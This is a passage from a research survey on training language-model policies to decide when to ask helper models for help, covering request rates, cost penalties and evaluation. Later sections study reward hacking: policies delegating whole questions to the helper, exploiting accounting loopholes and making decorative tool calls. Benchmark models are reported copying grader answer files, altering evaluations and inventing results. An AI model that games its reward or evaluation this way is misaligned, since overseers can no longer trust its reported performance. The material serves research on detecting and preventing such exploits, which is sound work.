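Zeng and colleagues did not report a policy trained without a helper. Their starting score comes from an untrained model, and the policy was then trained for 600 steps to give answers that exact match accepts. Some of its improvement may therefore come from how it words its answers. This could also help explain why the 8-billion-parameter policy scored slightly higher than its helper. Qwen3-4B still improved substantially on BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of spelling, from 62.6 to 73.5.

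### What the policies ask, and how often

Zeng and colleagues trained policies that ask more often on hard questions than on easy ones, but the size of the difference is unclear. They report that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B score 9.6 and 10.9 points higher on necessity than a policy that always asks, which puts them at about 60% and 61%. By the formula for that score, request rates on hard and easy questions then differ by about 20 points. But they also report request rates 57.5% and 50.7% lower on easy questions than on hard ones. If those are percentage points, the necessity scores should have been 79% and 75%. If they are relative reductions, Qwen3-4B asked on only about a third of the hard questions. It would then have needed about three turns each time it asked, because it averaged only 0.11 turns fewer than a system that sends every question once.

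The policy made about 0.89 requests per question, so asking selectively saved few requests. Its advantage over PAPILLON, the fixed pipeline that always asks, was mostly in accuracy, at 38.3 against 32.6. PAPILLON's small model had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trained policy gained from choosing when to ask or from writing better requests and using the replies better.

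FlyBy learned to ask for help repeatedly, despite supervised examples with one request each and instructions that one was normally enough. During reinforcement learning, the number of turns rose, and the policy came to alternate between reasoning and short, cheap questions. The replies averaged 105 tokens. Lee and colleagues also tried forcing the trained policy to use one helper throughout. When it was free to choose among helpers, the policy did almost as well as it did with only the strongest, at close to the cost of using only the cheapest.

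These replies rarely revealed the answer. Lee and colleagues showed the base model a problem together with one reply and had it answer without reasoning at length. Its accuracy was 12.2% with the reply and 10.2% without it. In the same check, the policy obtained a reply in at least 86% of attempts (692 of 800). That may well be the right rate for hard problems, but the main tests contained only hard problems, so they don't show whether the policy asks for help less often on easy ones.

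xRouter, the policy trained by Qian and colleagues, learned simpler habits. It could call models such as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B over at most three turns. It settled into analyzing the question, picking a model and formatting the response. Qian and colleagues had hoped it would instead learn to switch models after seeing an intermediate result or to have several models refine an answer. It did vary which model it picked, using as many as seven on some tests.

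They attribute this to weak exploration. Once a policy finds a simple routine that usually works, it is unlikely to discover a complicated one that works better. They probably also contributed to the problem by switching off simultaneous and chained calls to control cost.

The difference from FlyBy may also come from what the helpers could do. xRouter could hand over a whole question, and then often had nothing left to ask. FlyBy's software rejected requests that copied too much of the problem, and its helpers had instructions not to solve it. FlyBy's policy therefore had to work out what it was missing, and each reply could reveal another gap.

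Giving a model more possible actions can also make it harder for the model to learn which to use. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) trained a coordinator to distribute grade-school math problems among three fixed models. A version limited to three routes reached 98.2% accuracy at about half the cost of always using the strongest model, which reached 97.1%. A version with 189 possible combinations of actions reached 96.1%. When both versions faced the same problems, the simpler one was more accurate and cost a little over half as much as the other. The setup was artificial, since the prices were invented and the software allowed up to three attempts at each problem, which requires knowing when an answer is wrong.

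### What changes when the price changes

In theory, a higher penalty should remove the least useful requests first, and the policy of Zeng and colleagues seems to have behaved this way. Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.8 cut 0.43 turns per question and lowered exact match by 3.3 points, so the dropped requests had been adding about 8 points each. At the usual setting, the policy gained 17.4 points from about 0.89 turns, or roughly 20 points per turn. The comparison is rough because some of the 17.4-point gain came from training.

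In FlyBy, the weight on cost, λ, mainly affected which helper the policy used. The number of turns rose during training at all three values of λ, but the policy shifted toward the expensive helpers only at the lowest value.

For xRouter, raising λ did not steadily reduce spending. The table gives simple averages over eight mathematics and coding tests. Every model in it acted as the router and could answer alone or call the others.

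| Router | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 39.0% | 0.94¢ |
| xRouter, low λ | 71.4% | 0.69¢ |
| xRouter, middle λ | 72.6% | 0.58¢ |
| xRouter, high λ | 71.1% | 0.65¢ |
| GPT-5-nano, untrained as a router | 71.1% | 0.31¢ |
| GPT-5, untrained as a router | 74.5% | 2.73¢ |

The version with the highest λ cost more than the one with the middle value. On another group of tests, it cut spending on graduate-level science questions by more than 70%, but accuracy fell from about 71% to 61%. On LiveBench, a broad test of general abilities, it cost about 23% more than the other two versions.

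Qian and colleagues suggest that an extreme penalty lowers accuracy, and that training then restores accuracy in ways that make costs unpredictable. Normalization is another likely cause. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that still divides by the standard deviation, so λ cancels out whenever all attempts at a question succeed. They also report only one trained model for each value of λ, and two runs with the same λ could differ by this much.

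The middle version of xRouter cost 79% less than using GPT-5 as the router and was two points less accurate. But GPT-5-nano, which had no training as a router and answered most questions itself, came within two points of xRouter's accuracy at about half the cost. Training turned a weak 7-billion-parameter model into a useful router, though an operator with access to a cheap and capable model might not need one.

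ARIA's results show how a higher penalty on consultations can remove the more useful ones. With the penalty λ at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50, ARIA made 2.78, 2.03 and 1.55 consultations per software task and solved 48%, 34% and 29.3% of tasks. Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.35 removed 0.75 consultations per task and lowered the solve rate by 14 percentage points, or about 19 points per consultation removed. The average consultation at λ = 0.10 had added only 11 points.

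The controller with λ at 0.35 did badly on its own reward. Each consultation carried a penalty of about 0.103, so the controller earned 0.34 − 2.03 × 0.103, or 0.13 per task. With the same penalty, the original controller would have earned 0.19, and a controller that never consulted would have earned 0.18. The new controller probably did worse because Sowietzki and colleagues built it from attempts made under the lower penalty instead of training it again.

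RelayLLM's experiments removed parts of its three-case reward, called the full reward in the table, instead of changing a single price.

| Version | Accuracy | Text from the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus the helper's share of the text | 49.30% | 0.43% |
| Full reward | 49.52% | 1.07% |
| Full reward without the bonus for working alone | 49.34% | 4.10% |
| Full reward without the reward for asking when all attempts fail | 47.56% | 0.65% |
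| Full reward, training questions not filtered | 48.76% | 3.30% |

Without the bonus, the helper wrote almost four times as much text and accuracy stayed the same, so most of the extra text was useless. Keeping training questions that the helper usually got wrong also made the policy ask for help more often and slightly lowered its accuracy. The reward for asking when all attempts fail made the largest difference to accuracy. With that part removed, the full reward did worse than the simple one, perhaps because the remaining parts favored working alone too strongly.

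Training with the full reward scored only 0.22 points higher than training with plain subtraction, and it used two and a half times as much text from the helper. An operator who pays for that text would have good reason to prefer the simpler reward.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the policy should choose the length of the help, by training versions that each requested a fixed 20, 100 or 500 tokens. The 100-token version was about as accurate as the flexible one but took more of its text from the helper (2.87%). The 500-token version reached 51.17% accuracy and took 5.37% of its text from the helper. So choosing the length saved tokens, but the flexible policy still asked for too little help for someone who cared mainly about accuracy.

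### Stronger policies and stronger helpers

Zeng and colleagues found that stronger policies asked for help less often, as one would expect, but the differences were small. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.04 fewer turns than Qwen3-4B and 0.14 fewer than the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy. Llama models generally asked more than Qwen models.

RelayLLM shows the opposite pattern. With the full reward, the helper wrote 0.77% of the text for the 0.6-billion-parameter policy and 1.07% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. With the simple reward, the shares were 0.31% and 0.43%. Because these figures measure text rather than requests, the weaker policy may have asked more often but for shorter passages. It may also have learned to ask less because it gained less from help, as Lee and colleagues found when they gave hints to models of different sizes. A stronger policy needs help less but can make better use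 of it, so it may learn to ask either more or less than a weaker one.

Training with a stronger helper led to fewer requests. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-235B as its helper, it averaged 0.10 fewer turns than when they trained it with a weaker 70-billion-parameter helper. It tended to split a problem into several requests for the weaker helper, but more often sent the stronger one a single combined request.

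This adjustment happened during training. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the helper, Qwen3-235B, with the stronger Qwen3-Max after training, exact match rose by 3.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for Qwen3-8B. The policies benefited from better replies, but the number of turns hardly changed. An ideal policy would probably have changed its behavior, since a better helper makes some extra requests worthwhile and some existing ones unnecessary.

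FlyBy also kept most of its gain when paired with new helpers. Its pass@8 was 43.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 44.0% with HY3, compared with 46.0% for the DeepSeek models used in training. RelayLLM was most accurate with the helper used in training, and slightly less accurate with a larger model from the same family.

The form of the help may explain the difference. FlyBy and Zeng and colleagues' policies receive a message and then write their own reasoning, while a RelayLLM helper writes directly into the small model's text. Even a more capable helper can disrupt what the small model writes next if its style is different. Huang and colleagues also attribute the result to a mismatch between the helpers used in training and testing.

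The RelayLLM policies also did better with a helper no stronger than themselves than with no helper. They had apparently come to rely on having part of their text written for them. Blocking requests may therefore lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the helper's knowledge, which may explain some of the 5.4 points that depended on help.

What the policies learned can also carry over to new subjects. Huang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but their 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 49.8% for the version trained without a helper.

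xRouter coped with a larger set of models too. Qian and colleagues added five models to its list, and its accuracy on four tests stayed level or improved. Its spending also rose, because it chose stronger and more expensive models. Without new training, then, an operator may find that a longer list of helpers changes the bill.

### Models that need examples first

Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B rarely produced a well-formed request for help during training, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. The few it did produce were often incoherent and brought no useful reply. After training, the model was about as accurate as before and seldom asked for help, even on questions it couldn't answer.

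RelayLLM successfully trained a model of the same size after a supervised warm-up. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 27.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.9% after training without a helper. The tasks differ, and RelayLLM's requests specify only a number of tokens, which is much easier than writing a question. Still, the result suggests small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to ask.

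Lee and colleagues used only 475 supervised examples, but they had to choose them carefully. They looked for points in failed attempts where asking for help turned failure into success, meaning that the model failed in all four continuations without help and succeeded in at least three of four with it. This left 95 examples from 800 problems.

Training on the complete attempts produced a model that rarely asked for help, because the request is a tiny part of a long text. Adding examples that trained only the request made the model ask, but it often asked again after receiving a reply. A further set of examples therefore trained only the first words after the reply. A model thus has to learn both to ask and to return to its own work afterward.

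Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to route, but could not get Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-3B to learn it. They attribute Qwen3-4B's failure to its strong habit of reasoning by itself, and recommend showing models examples of good routing before reinforcement learning. But Zeng and colleagues got Qwen3-4B to learn to ask without supervised examples. Whether a model learns to ask therefore depends on the form of the request, the instructions and the reward, as well as on the model.

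### Timing or access?

Only Sowietzki and colleagues directly compared learned timing with random placement. They used SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a telecom company. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| When advice came | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| At random points | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
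| At the first four opportunities | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| By a hand-written rule | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| When ARIA chose | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Expensive model does the whole task | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, advice at random moments added 10 points, and ARIA's better timing added another 20, or about two-thirds of its total gain. The amount of advice was similar, with 2.53 consultations per task at random moments and 2.78 with ARIA.

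On the other two benchmarks, access to advice mattered more. Random placement produced about 70% of the gain on Terminal-Bench and 64% on τ²-bench. ARIA's advantage over random placement on Terminal-Bench was 6 successes in 150 attempts, which could easily be chance. On τ²-bench it was 9 in 120, but random placement used 12% fewer consultations, so part of ARIA's advantage may come from getting more advice.

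On the software tasks, it often helped to save a consultation for the end. More than half of ARIA's consultations on these tasks came just before the cheap model submitted its work. A system that consulted at every opportunity, up to a limit of four, often used up its consultations too early. With a limit of ten, it scored 54.7% at a cost of $27.81, while ARIA scored 48% and cost less. The two had almost equal excess recovery.

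The hand-written rule was to request advice near the beginning and end of a task and when progress stalled. It provided about two-thirds of the benefit of timing on SWE-bench Verified and did as well as ARIA on Terminal-Bench. On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, it did slightly worse than random placement. ARIA placed 82% of its consultations in the middle of those tasks, so a rule that suited software repair fit them poorly.

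Without training in when to ask for help, the language model that coordinates the work asked too rarely. It consulted the advisor only 0.41 times per software task, usually late. It still solved 29.3% of the tasks, more than random placement did with six times as many consultations. Its few requests seem to have been well chosen, but the comparison is less exact because the advisor joined the work in a different way in this version.

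The evidence on timing is weaker for language models that learn to ask by themselves than for a separate controller like ARIA. Huang and colleagues found that RelayLLM scored 6.9 points higher than a random router when the helper wrote the same share of the text, 1.07%. But the router sends whole questions to one model or the other, so at that share it sends only about one question in a hundred to the large model and gains almost nothing. A test of timing would have placed RelayLLM's short requests at random points in the small model's text.

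Lee and colleagues took points where FlyBy asked for help and compared asking with thinking for up to 512 more tokens. Asking raised the base model's chance of finishing correctly by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while further thinking added almost nothing. So FlyBy asks at points where more thinking is not a good substitute for help. The experiment doesn't show whether asking at some other point would have helped as much.

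Results from simpler systems suggest that access to a helper explains much of FlyBy's gain. On a single attempt, the base model solved 4.8% of the problems. Telling it that it could ask for help raised this to 6.9%. Having it send one question to the cheapest helper before it began to reason raised it to 14.0% without any training. The full FlyBy policy reached 16.9%. One question at the start produced about three-quarters of FlyBy's gain on a single attempt and about half of its gain in pass@8.

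FlyBy's advantage over that opening question was larger on harder problems. Lee and colleagues reason that a general question asked at the start is less likely to bring up the specific fact needed to solve a hard problem. FlyBy was also cheaper, at 0.093 cents per attempt compared with 0.107. But the two systems also differ in training, number of requests and choice of helpers, and no experiment has yet separated these effects from the effect of timing.

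## How can a policy earn reward by asking too little or too much?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes reward hacking as earning a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in how a task is evaluated instead of accomplishing the task. Reward hacking is closely related to *specification gaming*, the broader term for satisfying the letter of an objective but not its intent. A policy that asks for help too rarely or too often may be hacking its reward, but the same behavior can also come from training that went wrong or from a penalty for asking that the trainer chose deliberately.

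### Three explanations for the same behavior

Suppose a policy answers 50% of questions correctly on its own and could answer 75% correctly with one request, but never asks. A correct answer is worth 1. The table gives the policy's average reward per question under three reward functions.

| Reward | Never ask | Always ask | Why the policy never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 deducted per request | 0.50 | 0.45 | It responds correctly to the price |
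| 0.1 deducted per request | 0.50 | 0.65 | Training has failed to find the better policy |
| 0.1 deducted per request, and a bonus of 0.2 for making none | 0.70 | 0.65 | It exploits the bonus |

The 0.3 penalty and the bonus create the same incentive, since never asking earns 0.05 more in both cases. A trainer who deducts 0.3 has decided that a gain of 25 percentage points isn't worth a request, but one who adds a bonus to discourage wasteful requests probably didn't mean to discourage useful ones too. Whether a policy is hacking its reward therefore depends on what the trainer intended, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

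Failed training is easier to recognize because some simple alternative would earn more reward. A trainer can check for this by calculating the reward for always asking, never asking or following a hand-written rule. The ARIA controller with λ at 0.35 is an example, since it would have earned more by never consulting the advisor.

In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether to reason step by step before answering. This resembles deciding whether to ask for help, because reasoning takes more computation and only sometimes improves the answer. The model responded to penalties as intended. When the penalty was 0.1 for skipping needed reasoning and 0.3 for reasoning unnecessarily, it reasoned on 43.1% of benchmark questions and scored 59.7% on average. With the values swapped, it reasoned on 67.7% and scored 64.4%.

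### Asking too little

The clearest observed exploit of this kind involves a tool instead of a helper model. *S1-VL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that can write Python code to crop or mark up scientific images as it reasons. Part of its reward was a score for efficient tool use, and attempts with no tool calls earned that score in full. The policy learned never to use the tool.

The corrected efficiency score is 0 for no calls and 1 for one call, then falls gradually to 0 at eight calls. It has a weight of 0.1, and any attempt that uses the tool earns a further 0.1. These changes remove the incentive to avoid the tool, but a correct answer with one call now earns 0.2 more than a correct answer with none, even if the image needed no editing. The formula implies that the best policy makes one call on every question, unless other parts of the reward offset this difference. However,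 *S1-VL* also tried to prevent indiscriminate tool use in an earlier stage by training on examples in which reasoning without the tool was enough.

When the trainer subtracts a penalty for requests from the reward on every attempt, a policy can also learn to stop asking for help before it has learned to use it, because a failed attempt loses less reward if it made no requests.

Suppose a policy solves 5% of a group of questions alone. At the start of training, asking for help raises this only to 10% because its requests are poor, but with practice asking would raise it to 70%. If each request reduces the reward by 0.2, asking earns −0.10 on average at the start, compared with 0.05 for working alone. Training therefore discourages requests before the policy can learn to write good ones, even though asking would earn 0.50 once it had. With a success-gated reward, asking earns 0.08 even at the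 start, more than working alone, so the policy keeps practicing. This is the best argument for gating, which Lee and colleagues chose for a similar reason.

Zeng and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B model, which seldom asked for help after training, may have fallen into this trap. Its total reward settled at a low level and its reward for correct answers declined slightly, so it wasn't exploiting the reward. Qwen3-4B's reward rose steadily under the same rules. Zeng and colleagues attribute the smaller model's result to its weak ability to follow instructions, which they say kept it from exploring.

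The reward may have made this worse. The model loses one point for an incorrectly formatted output or for a request that the helper sends back as too vague. A correct answer earns one point, so a single bad request can cancel the reward for it. A model that can't yet write good requests does better in the short run by not asking, but then it gets no practice. A warm-up on examples, as in RelayLLM and FlyBy, teaches the model to write good requests before the penalties apply.

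In simpler systems too, not asking can look like a decision when it results from a lack of exploration. Sowietzki and colleagues set ARIA not to consult in any situation it never encountered in training, or where consulting and not consulting had the same estimated value. When ARIA doesn't consult, the reason may therefore be only that it has no data on the situation.

Lucky guessing raises a different problem. Suppose a policy knows nothing about a four-option question, so a guess is right 25% of the time, and a request would raise this to 40%. With a penalty of 0.2 per request, guessing earns more. That is reasonable if a wrong answer is merely useless, but a wrong answer about a drug dose can do harm that the reward doesn't count. If the trainer deducts *w* for each wrong answer, working alone earns p − w(1 − p) and asking earns q − w(1 − q) − c. The policy should then ask when

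(1 + w)(q − p) > c.

If *w* is 1, the gain of 15 points counts double and exceeds the penalty, so the policy should ask.

### Collapse to a single choice

When a policy is allowed to abstain, penalizing errors can teach it to abstain on every question, including those it would usually get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studied this failure in theory and simulation. In one simulation, the policy was right on 90% of one type of question and 20% of another, and the penalty for an error was 4.5. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering earns an average of 0.45 on the easier type and −3.4 on the harder type. The best policy answered about 47% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none.

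If both types of question are equally common, a policy that doesn't yet distinguish them loses about 1.5 points on average by answering, so it learns to abstain on everything. Once it stops answering, it can't learn that the easier questions are worth attempting. With a penalty of 1, answering earns 0.1 on average, and the collapse did not occur.

A policy that starts out asking equally often on all questions can learn to ask too little or too much. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and each request reduces the reward by 0.2. Help adds 0.60 to the chance of success on a fifth of the questions and 0.02 on the rest, so the best policy asks only on that fifth. But the average gain is 0.136, which is less than the penalty, so the policy learns to ask less on all questions. If requests fall to 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include one. With a penalty of 0.1,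 the average gain exceeds the penalty, and training initially pushes the policy toward asking on every question. A language model can read the question and may learn the difference before it reaches either extreme, so this example only illustrates a risk.

Lou and colleagues taught a model when to reason, then trained it on mathematics, where reasoning almost always helps. Afterward the model reasoned on nearly everything, even when the extra compute wasn't needed. On 1,000 everyday prompts, half of which needed reasoning, its decisions about whether to reason were right only 50.6% of the time. A policy trained only on questions that need help could similarly learn to ask every time.

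Leaving the token that determines whether the model reasons out of the training loss during the mathematics stage prevented the collapse. The model could then get better at mathematics without training directly changing that decision. Accuracy on the everyday prompts was 81.3% with this method. When the model chose to reason, it was right to do so 93.8% of the time, but these figures imply that it skipped reasoning on about a third of the prompts that needed it. A trainer could similarly leave the marker that opens a request for help out of the loss while training on an unbalanced set of questions.

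Training can also break down without any change in how often the model asks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, investigated why GRPO fails when it trains search agents like Search-R1. All four models they trained fell to zero reward within 300 steps. Yet in the two smaller models, whose searches they tracked, the share of valid searches stayed nearly constant up to the collapse, so these models had not learned to earn reward by searching less or more.

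The GRPO update itself caused the failure. Wrong attempts often begin with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts found the same documents as a search in a correct attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it discourages good searches that precede wrong answers. The model becomes less likely to produce its correct attempts, at first while the reward is still rising. The updates then grow larger and less stable until the model writes nonsense.

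Deng and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for updates that lower the probability of attempts with average or better rewards. With the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.480 exact match over seven datasets, up from 0.350 for the best version before the collapse.

Another problem was that one of their 3-billion-parameter models searched only once per question. The reward didn't penalize searching, so a search penalty can't explain this. They weakened the new penalty on the tokens of the final answer to discourage the model from answering too soon. Average exact match rose from 0.240 to 0.372 on questions that require combining several facts, but only from 0.520 to 0.530 on simpler questions, so the model had been losing accuracy mostly where one search wasn't enough.

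### Handing over the whole question

A policy can earn a high reward by sending the user's entire question to the helper and copying the reply, which Zeng and colleagues call a trivial way to get good answers efficiently. This is a legitimate strategy if the operator cares only about accuracy and the number of requests, and the policy then becomes a router. It fails if the operator also wants to protect the user's privacy or pay the helper for only part of the work.

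Zeng and colleagues guard against it with a privacy penalty. Another language model checks each request for personal details from the question, and the policy loses reward if it reveals any. In a sample of 200 cases, people agreed with this check 98.5% of the time. The trained Qwen3-4B revealed private details on 0.26% of questions, while the fixed pipeline PAPILLON did so on about a third.

When Zeng and colleagues removed the privacy penalty, the leakage rate was about 10 points higher and the policy's answers were no more accurate. Forwarding a question unchanged always reveals the private details, so the policy can't have done this on more than about a tenth of the questions. Other parts of the reward may have discouraged unchanged forwarding, since the helper can't answer a question about "the user's cousin" without more context.

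However, a privacy penalty doesn't stop the policy from handing the work to the other model. In the *Titanic* example, the policy could ask, "Which country is the director of *Titanic* from?" This reveals nothing about the user's tastes, but the policy then only has to copy the answer.

FlyBy's safeguards are meant to stop the policy from delegating the problem to the helper. Lee and colleagues tell the helper not to solve the problem and never show it the problem. During both training and use, a filter checks the policy's requests for eight-word sequences that also appear in the problem. During training, they also remove the reference answer from the helper's replies, so the policy can't earn reward by getting the helper to state it.

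A filter that compares sequences of words catches copying but can miss a thorough paraphrase. Deleting the reference answer from the reply can also remove legitimate help. If the policy asks where James Cameron comes from, "Canada" is both the missing fact and the final answer, so deletion would make the reply useless. Deletion is better suited to problems that still require reasoning after the reply, such as the physics and medical problems on which Lee and colleagues trained and tested FlyBy, than to simple factual questions, where it would work badly.

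### Asking when help isn't needed

Zeng and colleagues suggest that their Llama models asked for help more often than the Qwen models because reinforcement learning made the Llama models underconfident, so they stopped attempting questions they could have answered. Asking for help on such questions incurs the full penalty, so this was probably a training failure rather than an exploit. A policy that always asks for help on a question never tries to answer it alone, so it is never rewarded for doing so.

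Underconfidence is only a hypothesis, but a difference in ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without help, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had similar exact-match scores of 24.4 and 25.8. Llama gained less from training with the helper, reaching 38.9 while Qwen reached 43.1. The Qwen models are also built to reason at length before answering, which may have given them more chances to find an answer themselves.

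A model can earn reward by making too many calls if the reward credits useful calls but doesn't penalize useless ones. Dariani and colleagues tested such a reward on their chemistry model, giving credit for each expected tool call. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when only 3.15 were needed. It made nearly all the expected calls, but in 97% of attempts it reached its call limit without answering. When the reward also depended on the share of calls that were correct, the average came within 0.1 of the number needed.

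The limit on calls in that experiment eventually stopped each attempt, but it didn't teach the model to stop in time. Caps like this one and ARIA's are useful because they limit spending when a policy makes too many calls. But a cap sets the same limit for hard and easy tasks, so it can't replace a penalty for each call. Ma and colleagues also warn that a suitable number of calls doesn't prove that the policy is using the results.

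### Loopholes in the accounting

Some rewards that penalize asking for help still let the policy get part of that help without a penalty. The table lists the main loopholes in the rewards used to train policies to ask for help and the evidence that policies have exploited them.

| How the reward treats help | Possible loophole | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for each request or turn | Put several questions into one request | Zeng and colleagues observed combined requests, but the charge may not be the cause |
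| Charges for the helper's share of the text | Write more text, so that the share falls | Follows from the formula |
| Charges once for any number of requests on an easy question | Make more requests after the first | Follows from the formula |
| Charges only successful attempts | Spend freely when failure is likely | Follows from the formula |
| Pays for using the helper when every attempt fails | Have the helper write more on unsolved questions | Follows from the formula, with indirect support from an experiment |

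A policy that needs three facts may save the user time by asking for them in one request. Combining questions becomes a loophole when the operator pays for tokens but the reward penalizes turns. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, three separate questions reduce the reward by 0.15 and one combined request reduces it by 0.05, even if the helper writes the same amount of text. Qwen3-4B combined its questions more often with a stronger helper than with a weaker one, but both versions were penalized per turn, so the penalty can't explain the difference. The stronger helper was probably better at answering combined requests.

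ARIA's controller can't exploit the fixed penalty per consultation, because it only decides whether to consult the advisor, and other software puts together what the advisor reads. Penalizing the number of requests is riskier when the policy writes them itself.

A success-gated reward, such as the one used by Qian and colleagues, doesn't penalize spending on failed attempts. An operator could look for this spending by comparing the average amounts spent in failed and successful attempts. Higher spending in failed attempts wouldn't prove that the policy was using the loophole, since hard tasks need more help, but it would show how much money was spent without penalty.

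Huang and colleagues reward the policy for using the helper when every attempt fails, to encourage exploration on difficult questions. A failed attempt in which the helper wrote 60% of the text would earn 0.6. A successful attempt with the same share would earn only 0.4, because the share would be subtracted from its reward.

Their filter removed training questions that the helper usually got wrong, which reduced this risk. Suppose that asking gave the policy the same chance of success as the helper. On a question that the helper solves half the time, eight attempts that each ask for help would all fail only 0.4% of the time. On a question that the helper solves 5% of the time, all eight would fail 66% of the time, so the reward for failed requests would apply often.

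Without this filter, the helper's share of the text rose to 3.30%. The loophole could explain the rise, but removing the filter also made the training questions harder, which could explain it too. The share is also still far below the near-total delegation that the formula would reward on unsolved questions.

### Exploits measured in tool-using agents

The Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often models take improper shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The study tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, which could run commands, write programs, and read and edit files. Their tasks included cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. The models could not ask another model for help, so the benchmark provides evidence about how models exploit evaluations in general, not about how they decide when to ask.

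Thaman scored each run once for a correct result and once for signs of an exploit, so a correct run could also be flagged as an exploit. For example, one model copied precomputed answers from a file meant for the grader instead of searching the log. Other exploits included altering the evaluation and inventing intermediate results. Fixed rules flagged exploits using records of each model's actions. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 94% of the flags, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

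The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 was correct on 87.9% of tasks, among the best results, but 11.8% of its runs had an exploit.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero allow a closer comparison because they have the same architecture and initial training. V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 produced exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). This is good evidence that the two training methods led to different behavior, but not that reinforcement learning was the only cause, since the models' later training also differed in other ways.

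Thaman also reports a gap between the two models in each of the four types of task, but these per-type figures are less reliable. Based on the stated sample sizes, each model had about 70 scored runs per type, so a single exploit would produce a rate above 1%. The rates reported for V3, from 0.4% to 0.8%, are too low to be simple proportions of that many runs.

Exploits became more common when the tasks became harder to solve honestly. Thaman made versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and other complications, but left the opportunities for shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The two Claude models that had shown no exploits reached 1.8% and 1.2%, although those increases are too small to be conclusive by themselves.

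This matters when a policy learns to ask for help, because it needs help most on hard tasks. A helper can make the honest solution easier to reach, but a penalty on each request reduces the reward for reaching it with help. If a shortcut carries no penalty, a large penalty for asking could push the policy to take the shortcut rather than work alone. No experiment has tested this directly.

Thaman then made the evaluation harder to exploit. The changes restricted which files the model could read, protected the files used for grading, checked outputs more strictly and verified that the model had completed each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Most models therefore didn't need the shortcuts to succeed. Protecting the evaluation and restricting file access had the largest individual effects, but combining all the changes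 worked better than either alone.

Watching the model's reasoning would have been less reliable than hardening the environment, because 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came without an explicit justification. The other 72% included one, often presented as a way to save time. For a policy that asks another model for help, hardening the environment would include counting requests, calculating fees and storing reference answers in software that the policy can't read or change.

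## What if the model asks for help and ignores the answer?

A policy can ask for help at a sensible moment, receive a good reply and then write the answer it would have written anyway. An outcome reward can't detect this. Ma and colleagues call this problem in reinforcement learning *tool-call hacking*. They define it as earning high reward through well-formed tool calls and correct answers, while the policy's reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return.

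Search agents usually train on a weighted sum of two scores, one for correct format and one for a correct answer. Neither score is based on the content of the replies.

### Two signs of tool-call hacking

One sign is that the policy comes to use only one or two of its tools. Ma and colleagues track this with normalized entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. H is 1 if the policy uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. For DeepResearcher, a web research agent, H fell during training. When they retrained it with an extra tool, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. If the other 2.2% went to a third tool, H was about 0.22.

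Low entropy is weak evidence of hacking. A policy may use one tool nearly all the time because that tool is best, and still depend on every reply. With a single helper, H is undefined because it divides by log 1, which is 0. In DeepResearcher's case, though, relying mostly on one tool came with worse results. A language-model judge scored it lower on five of seven question sets after it was retrained with the extra tool.

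The other sign is *decorative calls*, requests whose replies have no effect on the model's reasoning or answer. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search reply with the single word "content", DeepResearcher wrote in its next step that it had found the information and would check something else.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can call a tool to zoom in on parts of an image. It compared two replies to the call: the crop the model requested and a random crop from the same image. For a model called DeepEyes, the requested crop raised the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong one by 0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the random crop raised it by 0.36. Most of the increase therefore came from making a call at all.

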